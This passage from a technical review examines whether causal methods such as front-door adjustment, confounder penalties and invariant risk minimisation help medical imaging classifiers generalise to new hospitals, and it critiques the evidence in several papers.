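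Zhang and colleagues did change the patient group between training and testing. They used 523 thyroid images from Fujian Provincial Hospital in China to distinguish two types of tumour. When they trained on men and tested on women, their method had an accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 70.4% for ResNet18. When they trained on women and tested on men, the figures were 67.2% and 66.6%. They also tested both networks on two other splits of the images. The networks were about equal on a random split, at 93.7%, but when the training and test lesions differed in appearance, the new method scored 77.6% and ResNet18 73.4%.

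A method that reduces reliance on shortcuts should have a larger advantage under a shift, so this result is the most favourable evidence for the design. However, it comes from a small dataset at one hospital and is reported without standard deviations. On the COVID-19 task, the researchers randomly split 14,486 images from 1,070 people, so images of the same person could be in both the training and test sets.

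*CausalMixNet* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prototypes with mixing inside the attention mechanism. Attention turns the features into queries, which represent what to look for, and keys and values, which represent what is available. One module mixes query patches within an image. Together with a task of ranking partly masked images, it is meant to produce a better mediator. Another module mixes key and value patches between images. Together with a module that relates distant parts of an image, it performs the step the paper describes as front-door adjustment.

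The abstract reports higher accuracy and F1 than existing methods on several datasets, with an average lead of 3% over the closest competitor. It also reports stable performance under added noise, gender bias and bias in lesion attributes. The 3% covers both in-domain and out-of-domain tests, so it does not show how large the lead was on unfamiliar data. The out-of-domain data may not come from another hospital, since a test on patients of the other sex could also count as out-of-domain.

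### The cross-modal Alzheimer's model

*Cross-modal Causal Intervention for Alzheimer's Disease Prediction* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) combines brain scans with text. The language model DeepSeek writes a structured summary of each person's clinical data. The paper's network, ADPC, then classifies the person as cognitively normal or as having mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or Alzheimer's disease.

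To produce the mediator M, the network lets the scan features attend to the text and the text features attend to the scan, joins the results and passes them through a further attention module. If F is the person's combined scan and text features, and d is the length of each feature list, the front-door step is

$$M_{do} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{F M^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) F, \qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{F M_{do}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) M.$$

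The first expression is meant to estimate the average over x′. As written, it is a weighted average of only the same person's features, so it has no term that corresponds to P(x′).

The data came from two American-led research collections: the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), with 2,398 people, and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), with 699. ADPC was 75.7% accurate on NACC and 80.7% on ADNI. The paper lists 67.6% and 72.0% for the best earlier method, *HOPE* (2024).

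These figures are not comparable. *HOPE* reports the same two numbers for a different task, which was to predict from an MRI scan alone which MCI patients would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Its networks also trained only on ADNI, so NACC was an external test for them, whereas ADPC trained on NACC. Most of the other baseline figures in Jin and colleagues' comparison also match those in *HOPE*.

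ADPC also had access to much more direct evidence. The paper's sample summary includes scores on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment and the Clinical Dementia Rating, which measure the impairment being diagnosed. Jin and colleagues say they removed diagnostic data that would reveal the diagnosis, but they also found that the network relied heavily on neurological assessments to identify Alzheimer's disease. It relied on age to recognise cognitively normal people, although age is one of the paper's main examples of a confounder.

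The ablation study removed the mediator module and the front-door step together. Accuracy on NACC fell from 75.7% to 72.2%, a difference of eight or nine people in a test set of about 240, and AUROC fell from 88.9% to 87.8%. Because both parts were removed at once, the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from losing the front-door step and how much from no longer exchanging information between scans and text. Jin and colleagues also trained and tested on each collection separately, and never tested a network trained on one collection on people from the other.

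### When the mediator is computed from the image

In these imaging networks, the mediator is a fixed function of the image, m = g(x). Conditions 2 and 3 then hold easily, because only the image affects m. But the formula requires P(y|m,x′) for every image x′, and the pair (m, x′) can occur only if g(x′) = m. For most images, no such case can exist, however much data the developer collects. The same problem arises when every smoker has tar and no non-smoker does.

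Averaging only over images that share the feature value avoids the impossible pairs, but the result is P(y|m), an ordinary prediction from the feature. In the two-hospital example, a feature that contains only the true sign gives a disease probability of 0.80 when the sign is present, and one that contains only the scanner mark gives 0.82 when the mark is present. The adjustment changes neither number. Whether the classifier uses a shortcut therefore depends on which feature the network learns, and ordinary training favours the mark.

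Random noise in the feature, such as dropout, could restore overlap. But the noise has no connection with the patient, so once the image x′ is known, the feature adds no information about the diagnosis, and P(y|m,x′) = P(y|x′). The inner sum becomes

$$\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x')\,P(x') = P(y),$$

and every patient receives the overall disease rate.

For a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy, that is the correct answer to the causal question, since changing an image does not change the disease. The disease affects the label through the biopsy, not through the image feature, and is itself an unrecorded common cause of image and label. An exact front-door adjustment would remove the disease's influence along with the hospital's. Zhang and colleagues' examples of confounders include the different origins of cancer cells, which are hard to separate from the diagnosis.

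If a doctor assigned the label by looking at the image, the overall disease rate is the wrong answer because condition 1 fails. The doctor did not use the network's internal feature, so that feature does not carry the image's effect on the label.

Developers could instead define Y as the network's prediction. The feature would then carry the image's whole effect on Y if the classifier had no other input, but in Zhang and colleagues' method and in PEMV-thyroid, the classifier also receives a global summary of the image directly. Even without this second input, the adjustment would have nothing to correct, because the hospital can influence the prediction only through the image. P(Y|do(x)) is therefore the network's ordinary output for x, including the effect of any shortcut.

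### Judging the modules by their performance

Developers can reply that they never meant to compute the formula exactly. Chen and colleagues describe their correction as "inspired by the front-door adjustment concept", and a network component can be useful without a valid causal derivation. For example, random mixing helped in Sui and colleagues' experiments on biased graphs.

This is a reasonable defence, but the front-door proof then no longer gives any reason to expect good results at a new hospital. That evidence has to come from experiments on unfamiliar data. It would also help to compare each module with one of the same size that mixes features without any causal design. Without this comparison, a gain could be due to the extra parameters or to a general benefit of mixing.

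The Alzheimer's model could have been tested externally, since *HOPE* had already used the same two collections, ADNI and NACC, for that purpose. *HOPE*'s accuracy was 4.4 points lower on NACC than on ADNI. The accuracy of a plain three-dimensional ResNet trained directly to predict which MCI patients would progress fell from 62.4% on ADNI to 54.3% on NACC.

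## Whether causal methods hold up better in new hospitals and populations

Most of the gains from rebalancing, penalties and backdoor adjustment were measured in experiments where researchers created the shift themselves, such as those of Müller and Berens and of Ding and colleagues. A hospital that installs a classifier faces a natural shift, which may be mild and usually involves several changes at once. The practical question is whether causal methods handle such shifts better than ordinary training that developers have tuned with equal care.

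Machine-learning researchers call this problem domain generalisation, where a domain is a source of data such as a hospital, a country or a population group. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best methods then available. It also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among its trained models. Developers usually have to make that choice without any diagnoses from the new hospital.

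### Causal features in tabular data

If causes have the same effects in different places, a model that predicts an outcome only from its causes should lose less accuracy in a new domain. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data. Seven of the tasks concern illness or hospital care, including diabetes, sepsis, readmission and death in hospital.

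Nastl and Hardt sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, where the domains were racial groups, they arrived at these sets:

| Set | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | sex, education, former smoking |
| Arguably causal (includes the causal set) | 17 | obesity, diet, current smoking |
| Anticausal | 6 | high blood pressure, heart disease |
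| All | 25 | |

"Arguably causal" covers features whose influence is uncertain or may run both ways. Obesity contributes to diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.

Each learning method was tuned over 50 trials, and models were selected by their accuracy on validation data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and new ones, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models using only the causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome. For predicting death in hospital, the causal set contained 5 of 7,491 features.

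The causal argument is that accuracy will stay stable across domains, so low accuracy alone would not refute it. In seven tasks, however, accuracy fell significantly less between familiar and new domains when models used all the features than when they used only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop only for death in hospital, where the models predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

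In all five tasks with anticausal features, adding them to the causal features raised accuracy in new domains. This result is the most relevant to diagnosis, because signs of disease are anticausal, meaning they are effects of the disease.

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theoretical guarantee that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error when every cause is recorded and the features can change by any amount. Under milder changes, another predictor can be more accurate. They also suggest that if the domains are reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the recorded features. In the running example, the weights depend on the hospital and the diagnosis, so the best classifier for the training data fails when the disease rates swap.

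### Unstable causes and stable non-causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that these datasets did not meet the theory's conditions. They examined three tasks in which the causal features had done especially badly: predicting income, public health insurance and voting. Many causal and arguably causal features were among those whose relationship to the outcome changed most across domains, including place of birth and race for income, and age for public insurance. For many non-causal features, this relationship hardly changed, so the models with all the features had more stable information to use.

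Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified features or unrecorded confounders distorted the relationships. Nastl and Hardt had checked for misclassification by removing or adding single features and by trying 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost no subset beat the full set, and the exceptions all came from a task about students' answers to test questions. These checks cannot rule out unrecorded confounders.

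The reply also includes a simulation, with outcomes generated by

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}.$$

Here x is the causal feature, **r** contains the features the paper calls non-causal, and s is 1 in the training data. The model with all the features was more accurate when s was also 1 in the test data, but the model with only x was more accurate when s was −1. The equation guarantees this result. In the equation, **r** also helps determine y, so "non-causal" is a questionable label. Still, the simulation shows that which model is more accurate depends on whether the relationship between **r** and y reverses in the test data.

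The reply explains why the causal features did badly but does not give developers a better way to choose features. Developers, too, have to rely on expert knowledge, and they cannot check whether a relationship is stable at a hospital that has not yet supplied data. Machlanski and colleagues themselves warn against using only causes for diagnosis, because symptoms are effects of the illness.

### Hidden confounders that shift

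*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the pattern to unrecorded confounders whose distribution differs between domains. When such a confounder affects both the features and the outcome, P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can both change, so methods that assume one of them stays fixed may fail.

They compared ordinary training with two methods that use domain labels. Group-robust training, also called Group DRO, minimises the average loss R of whichever group g the model handles worst:

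$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta).$$

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features φ(x) on which one classifier f is the best possible in every training domain e:

$$\min_{\phi,f} \sum_e R_e(f \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f \in \arg\min_{f'} R_e(f' \circ \phi) \ \text{for every } e.$$

Reddy and colleagues tuned all three methods on five tabular tasks, again choosing settings by accuracy on validation data from the training domains. The table gives the resulting accuracies.

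| Method | Five-task average, familiar domains | Five-task average, new domains | Readmission, new domain | Diabetes, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.7% | 80.9% | 61.8% | 83.2% |
| Group-robust training | 82.5% | 79.6% | 57.6% | 82.9% |
| IRM | 67.7% | 65.5% | 50.9% | 43.5% |

Ordinary and group-robust training both lost about 2.8 points in new domains. IRM's diabetes result had a standard deviation of 32 points, and always giving the more common answer would have been right at least half the time. IRM evidently failed to train reliably on this task, so its result is weak evidence about whether invariance is a good goal.

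The running example suggests why both methods can fail to help even when training succeeds. If the two hospitals are the domains, the scanner mark gives the right diagnosis for 82% of patients in each domain, and the true sign does so for 80%. Group-robust training with hospitals as groups therefore still favours the mark. It favours the sign only if the groups combine hospital and diagnosis, because the mark is right for only 10% of the healthy patients at A. Reddy and colleagues define robust training by domain, while Nastl and Hardt used domains as groups in one version and outcomes in another.

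IRM has a different problem in this example. A patient with the true sign has a 97% probability of disease at hospital A and 31% at hospital B, so no single classifier based on the sign is best at both. Even a constant prediction fails IRM's condition, because the overall disease rates differ.

Reddy and colleagues' evidence for hidden confounding is weaker than their accuracy results. They found several types of shift in eight datasets and took this as a sign of hidden confounders, but changes in labelling rules or in recorded variables could produce similar shifts. For seven datasets, they also estimated the mutual information between outcome and domain, given the features, at 1.9 to 2.1, which is impossible because this quantity cannot exceed 1 bit when the outcome is yes-or-no.

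Their main theorem implies that, under hidden confounding, the features are equally informative about the outcome in the pooled data and within domains. The running example contradicts this. The sign and the mark together reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis by 0.34 (in the units of cross-entropy loss) in the pooled data, but by only 0.07 once the hospital is known, because most of the information in the pooled data comes from telling the hospitals apart.

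Independently of the theorem, Reddy and colleagues recommend adding variables that can serve as proxies for the hidden confounder, even if those variables do not cause the outcome. In one simulation, the outcome rose with x within each domain but fell with x in a regression on the pooled data. Adding summary statistics of x for each domain, such as its mean and quantiles, corrected the direction. A new hospital could calculate such summaries from its images without knowing any diagnoses.

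Their results also show that adding features does not always improve accuracy. Without tuning, boosted decision trees were 69.9% accurate in new domains with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. Nearly all of the gain came from features that may well be causes. An ordinary neural network was slightly less accurate with all the features (73.3%) than with the arguably causal ones (73.8%).

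### From tables to images

The tabular results apply only partly to images. Experts can classify a column such as "education" as causal or not, but they can't do this for a pixel. A biopsy-confirmed disease causes the image, so a developer who kept only the causes of the disease would have to discard the image. Nastl and Hardt's results are therefore evidence against using only causes, but not direct evidence against rebalancing or dependence penalties, which are meant to keep the signs of disease and remove traces of the hospital.

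Shortcuts may also be stronger in images, where traces of the hospital are often widespread. Nastl and Hardt leave other types of data to future research and mention promising results for causal methods on photographs of wild animals.

However, discarding too much information can also be a mistake with images. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) studied pneumothorax detection with one training source and four test sets that differed in patient age or hospital. It found that using well-chosen regions outside the marked abnormality could improve performance on the new data.

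### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Many developers of networks with confounder dictionaries or front-door modules trained and tested them on the same image collections, so their results are little evidence of how the networks would perform at new hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide a larger test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, pleural effusion, pneumothorax or the absence of any finding. They wanted to remove shortcuts based on age, race and sex, so they compared ordinary training with resampling, group-robust training, two forms of adversarial training and averaging a network's parameters over the course of training.

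The main measure was the fairness gap, the difference between two patient groups in the rate of the more harmful error. With ordinary training, the rate at which networks missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group-robust and adversarial training could close this gap on the Boston data while keeping a similar AUROC.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five outside datasets: one from Stanford, two from Bethesda, one from Alicante in Spain and one from Hanoi. A small gap in Boston often did not mean a small gap elsewhere. The two gaps were negatively correlated in five of the 16 combinations of task and patient attribute, and had only a weak positive correlation in another three.

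The preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) compares the methods at these outside sites. For each method, the researchers kept only networks with a satisfactory AUROC in Boston, then chose the one with the smallest fairness gap there. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, adversarial training had the smallest average gap. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ for that method's advantage over ordinary training. A rank test on 42 combinations cannot produce a value that small, so the researchers probably counted the 1,000 random resamples of the combinations as separate observations, which would greatly exaggerate the certainty.

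This is encouraging evidence for removing demographic information, but it concerns fairness, not overall accuracy. A gap between groups can also shrink because the network performs worse on the group it used to diagnose better.

In *CIV-DG*, Bai, Su and Nie (2026) report diagnostic performance at sources held out of training. For X-rays, they trained on two of the Boston, Stanford and NIH collections and tested on the third. For tissue slides, they used Camelyon17, a set of lymph node slides from five medical centres. They selected models using only validation data from the training sources. The table gives averages over five runs.

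| Version | Slides, accuracy | Slides, worst-group accuracy | X-rays, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 55.2% | 80.1% |
| Penalty without patient groups | 91.3% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
| Full method with random hospital variable | 92.1% | 66.9% | 82.5% |
| Full method | 93.2% | 70.5% | 84.2% |
| Best competing method for each measure | 92.5% | 69.9% | 83.5% |

The full method clearly outperformed ordinary training, but the control with a random hospital variable achieved about three quarters of the same gain on the slides and more than half on the X-rays. Much of the improvement therefore does not depend on knowing which hospital an image came from, but Bai and colleagues cite this control as proof that the gains come from causal guidance.

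The method's causal assumption is also doubtful. Its penalty pushes the network's average error towards the same value at every hospital, among patients of similar age and the same sex. This makes sense only if age and sex explain why disease rates differ between hospitals. According to Yang and colleagues, 20.0% of the Boston images and 38.6% of the Stanford images show pleural effusion, although the two hospitals' patients have nearly the same age distribution.

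In the running example, the penalty would discourage a network from using only the true sign, because the network can reduce the penalty by relying more on the scanner mark. A calibrated classifier that uses only the true sign predicts an average risk of 64% at hospital A, where 90% of patients are ill, so its average error there is 26 points. The best classifier for the training data also uses the mark, and its error is only 11 points.

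### Tissue slides and retinal images

Robust methods have more room to improve on ordinary methods where the ordinary ones fail badly. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* (2026) tested ten foundation models, none designed for causal adjustment, on tissue from held-out centres and scanners. The models still accurately identified whether a slide contained a tumour, but they became clearly less accurate at distinguishing several types of tissue. This loss did not show up in cross-validation that mixed all the sources.

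Ordinary training can leave more room for improvement on retinal images. *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) reports that ordinary training achieved AUROCs of 66.4%, 69.6% and 70.6% on three held-out datasets.

Pathology models are much worse at matching tissue across hospitals when a wrong match from the same hospital is available. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) tested whether models could pick which of two tissue patches showed the same class of tissue as a reference patch. On a large cancer collection, pathology models were right 63% to 69% of the time when all three patches came from one hospital. They were right only 18% to 44% of the time when the correct patch came from a different hospital than the reference and the wrong patch came from the same one. Guessing would give 50%, so the models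 often matched patches by hospital rather than by tissue. General models trained on both text and images lost less accuracy.

Two papers describe attempts to remove the hospital's influence from pathology models. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the models with a variant of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty. They report consistent improvements at other hospitals, even when the training data included no images from those hospitals. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) used adversarial training to remove hospital information and reports that the models largely maintained their accuracy in classifying disease.

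### Why benchmarks disagree

A method that ranks first on one benchmark may do badly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared how methods scored on several popular image benchmarks. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++.

One reason is that the benchmarks change the spurious correlation by different amounts. In the running example, the scanner mark predicts disease better than the true sign only while the disease rate at hospital A is above 87.5%, so the sign becomes the better predictor if the link between mark and disease weakens slightly after training. When a disease is hard to see, a shortcut can remain useful even after a substantial shift. If the sign were right for only 65% of patients, the mark would remain the better predictor until the rate fell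 below about 69% at A and rose above 31% at B.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) uses coloured digits to illustrate the effect of reversing a correlation. Colour had a 90% correlation with the label in one domain, an 80% correlation in a second, and the opposite relationship in a third. The standard methods did well in the first two domains and poorly in the third. Adding a domain with a reversed correlation of 80% brought the worst result much closer to the typical one.

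Many natural benchmarks contain no such reversal. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, a 2025 paper by Salaudeen and three co-authors, argues that this is why ordinary training so often performs best. Networks that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on these benchmarks' new data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line, so shortcuts are probably not doing serious harm there. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, provides theoretical evidence that a benchmark reliably tests causal methods if the non-causal correlation reverses or becomes weak enough.

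An average can also hide harm to some patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 networks on four chest X-ray collections and tested them on 71,433 Boston images. The networks' accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy in Boston. The researchers then searched for a subset of the Boston images that made this correlation as negative as possible, and found one of 55,000 images where it was −0.60. On that subset, which included most of the Boston images, networks that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate.

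The study chose the subset using one group of networks and checked it on another, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Among the images that networks most often misclassified, the correlation was near zero, so difficult cases alone don't explain the effect. The study compared different networks and training settings, not causal methods, so it doesn't show that a causal method would do better on the subset.

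A test at a single new hospital can also miss a shortcut if it reports only AUROC. Suppose a third hospital's scanner leaves the mark on every image. The best classifier for the training data then gives a probability of 0.95 to patients with the true sign and 0.53 to those without it. Its AUROC is 80%, the same as for a classifier that uses only the sign, because a mark on every image doesn't change how patients are ranked. But with a cut-off of 0.5, it diagnoses every patient as ill.

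### What a fair test needs

To test adjustment fairly, researchers need to know how the link between confounder and diagnosis differs between the training and test data. They should report results separately for hospitals where the link persists, weakens or reverses, since adjustment may well lower accuracy where it persists. Data from one hospital with one scanner cannot show a link between hospital or scanner and diagnosis, so some test sets have to combine several hospitals or scanners. All hospitals should also use the same rule to label diagnoses.

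Ordinary training should use the same pretrained network, data and number of tuning trials as the causal method. The comparison should also include rebalancing, because it accounted for nearly all of the improvement on Müller and Berens's X-rays. A control with shuffled hospital labels, like the one in *CIV-DG*, would show how much of any gain depends on the confounder.

In the running example, choosing a model by validation accuracy would favour a network that relies on the mark, because validation data from the training hospitals contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Researchers could instead rebalance the validation data or set aside one of the training hospitals for validation. They should fix the rule for choosing a model before they see any results from the test hospitals.

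The test should measure AUROC and calibration, along with sensitivity and false alarms at a cut-off chosen in advance. It should also include many hospitals, because even thousands of images from one new hospital show only how the method handles that hospital's shift.

Nastl and Hardt point to two medical problems where earlier research suggests that causal methods could help. One is predicting death from pneumonia outside hospital, where it would be dangerous to apply the learned rule that asthma lowers the risk. The other is predicting death in hospital after a change in the clinical information system, which can alter how staff record the same patient's condition.
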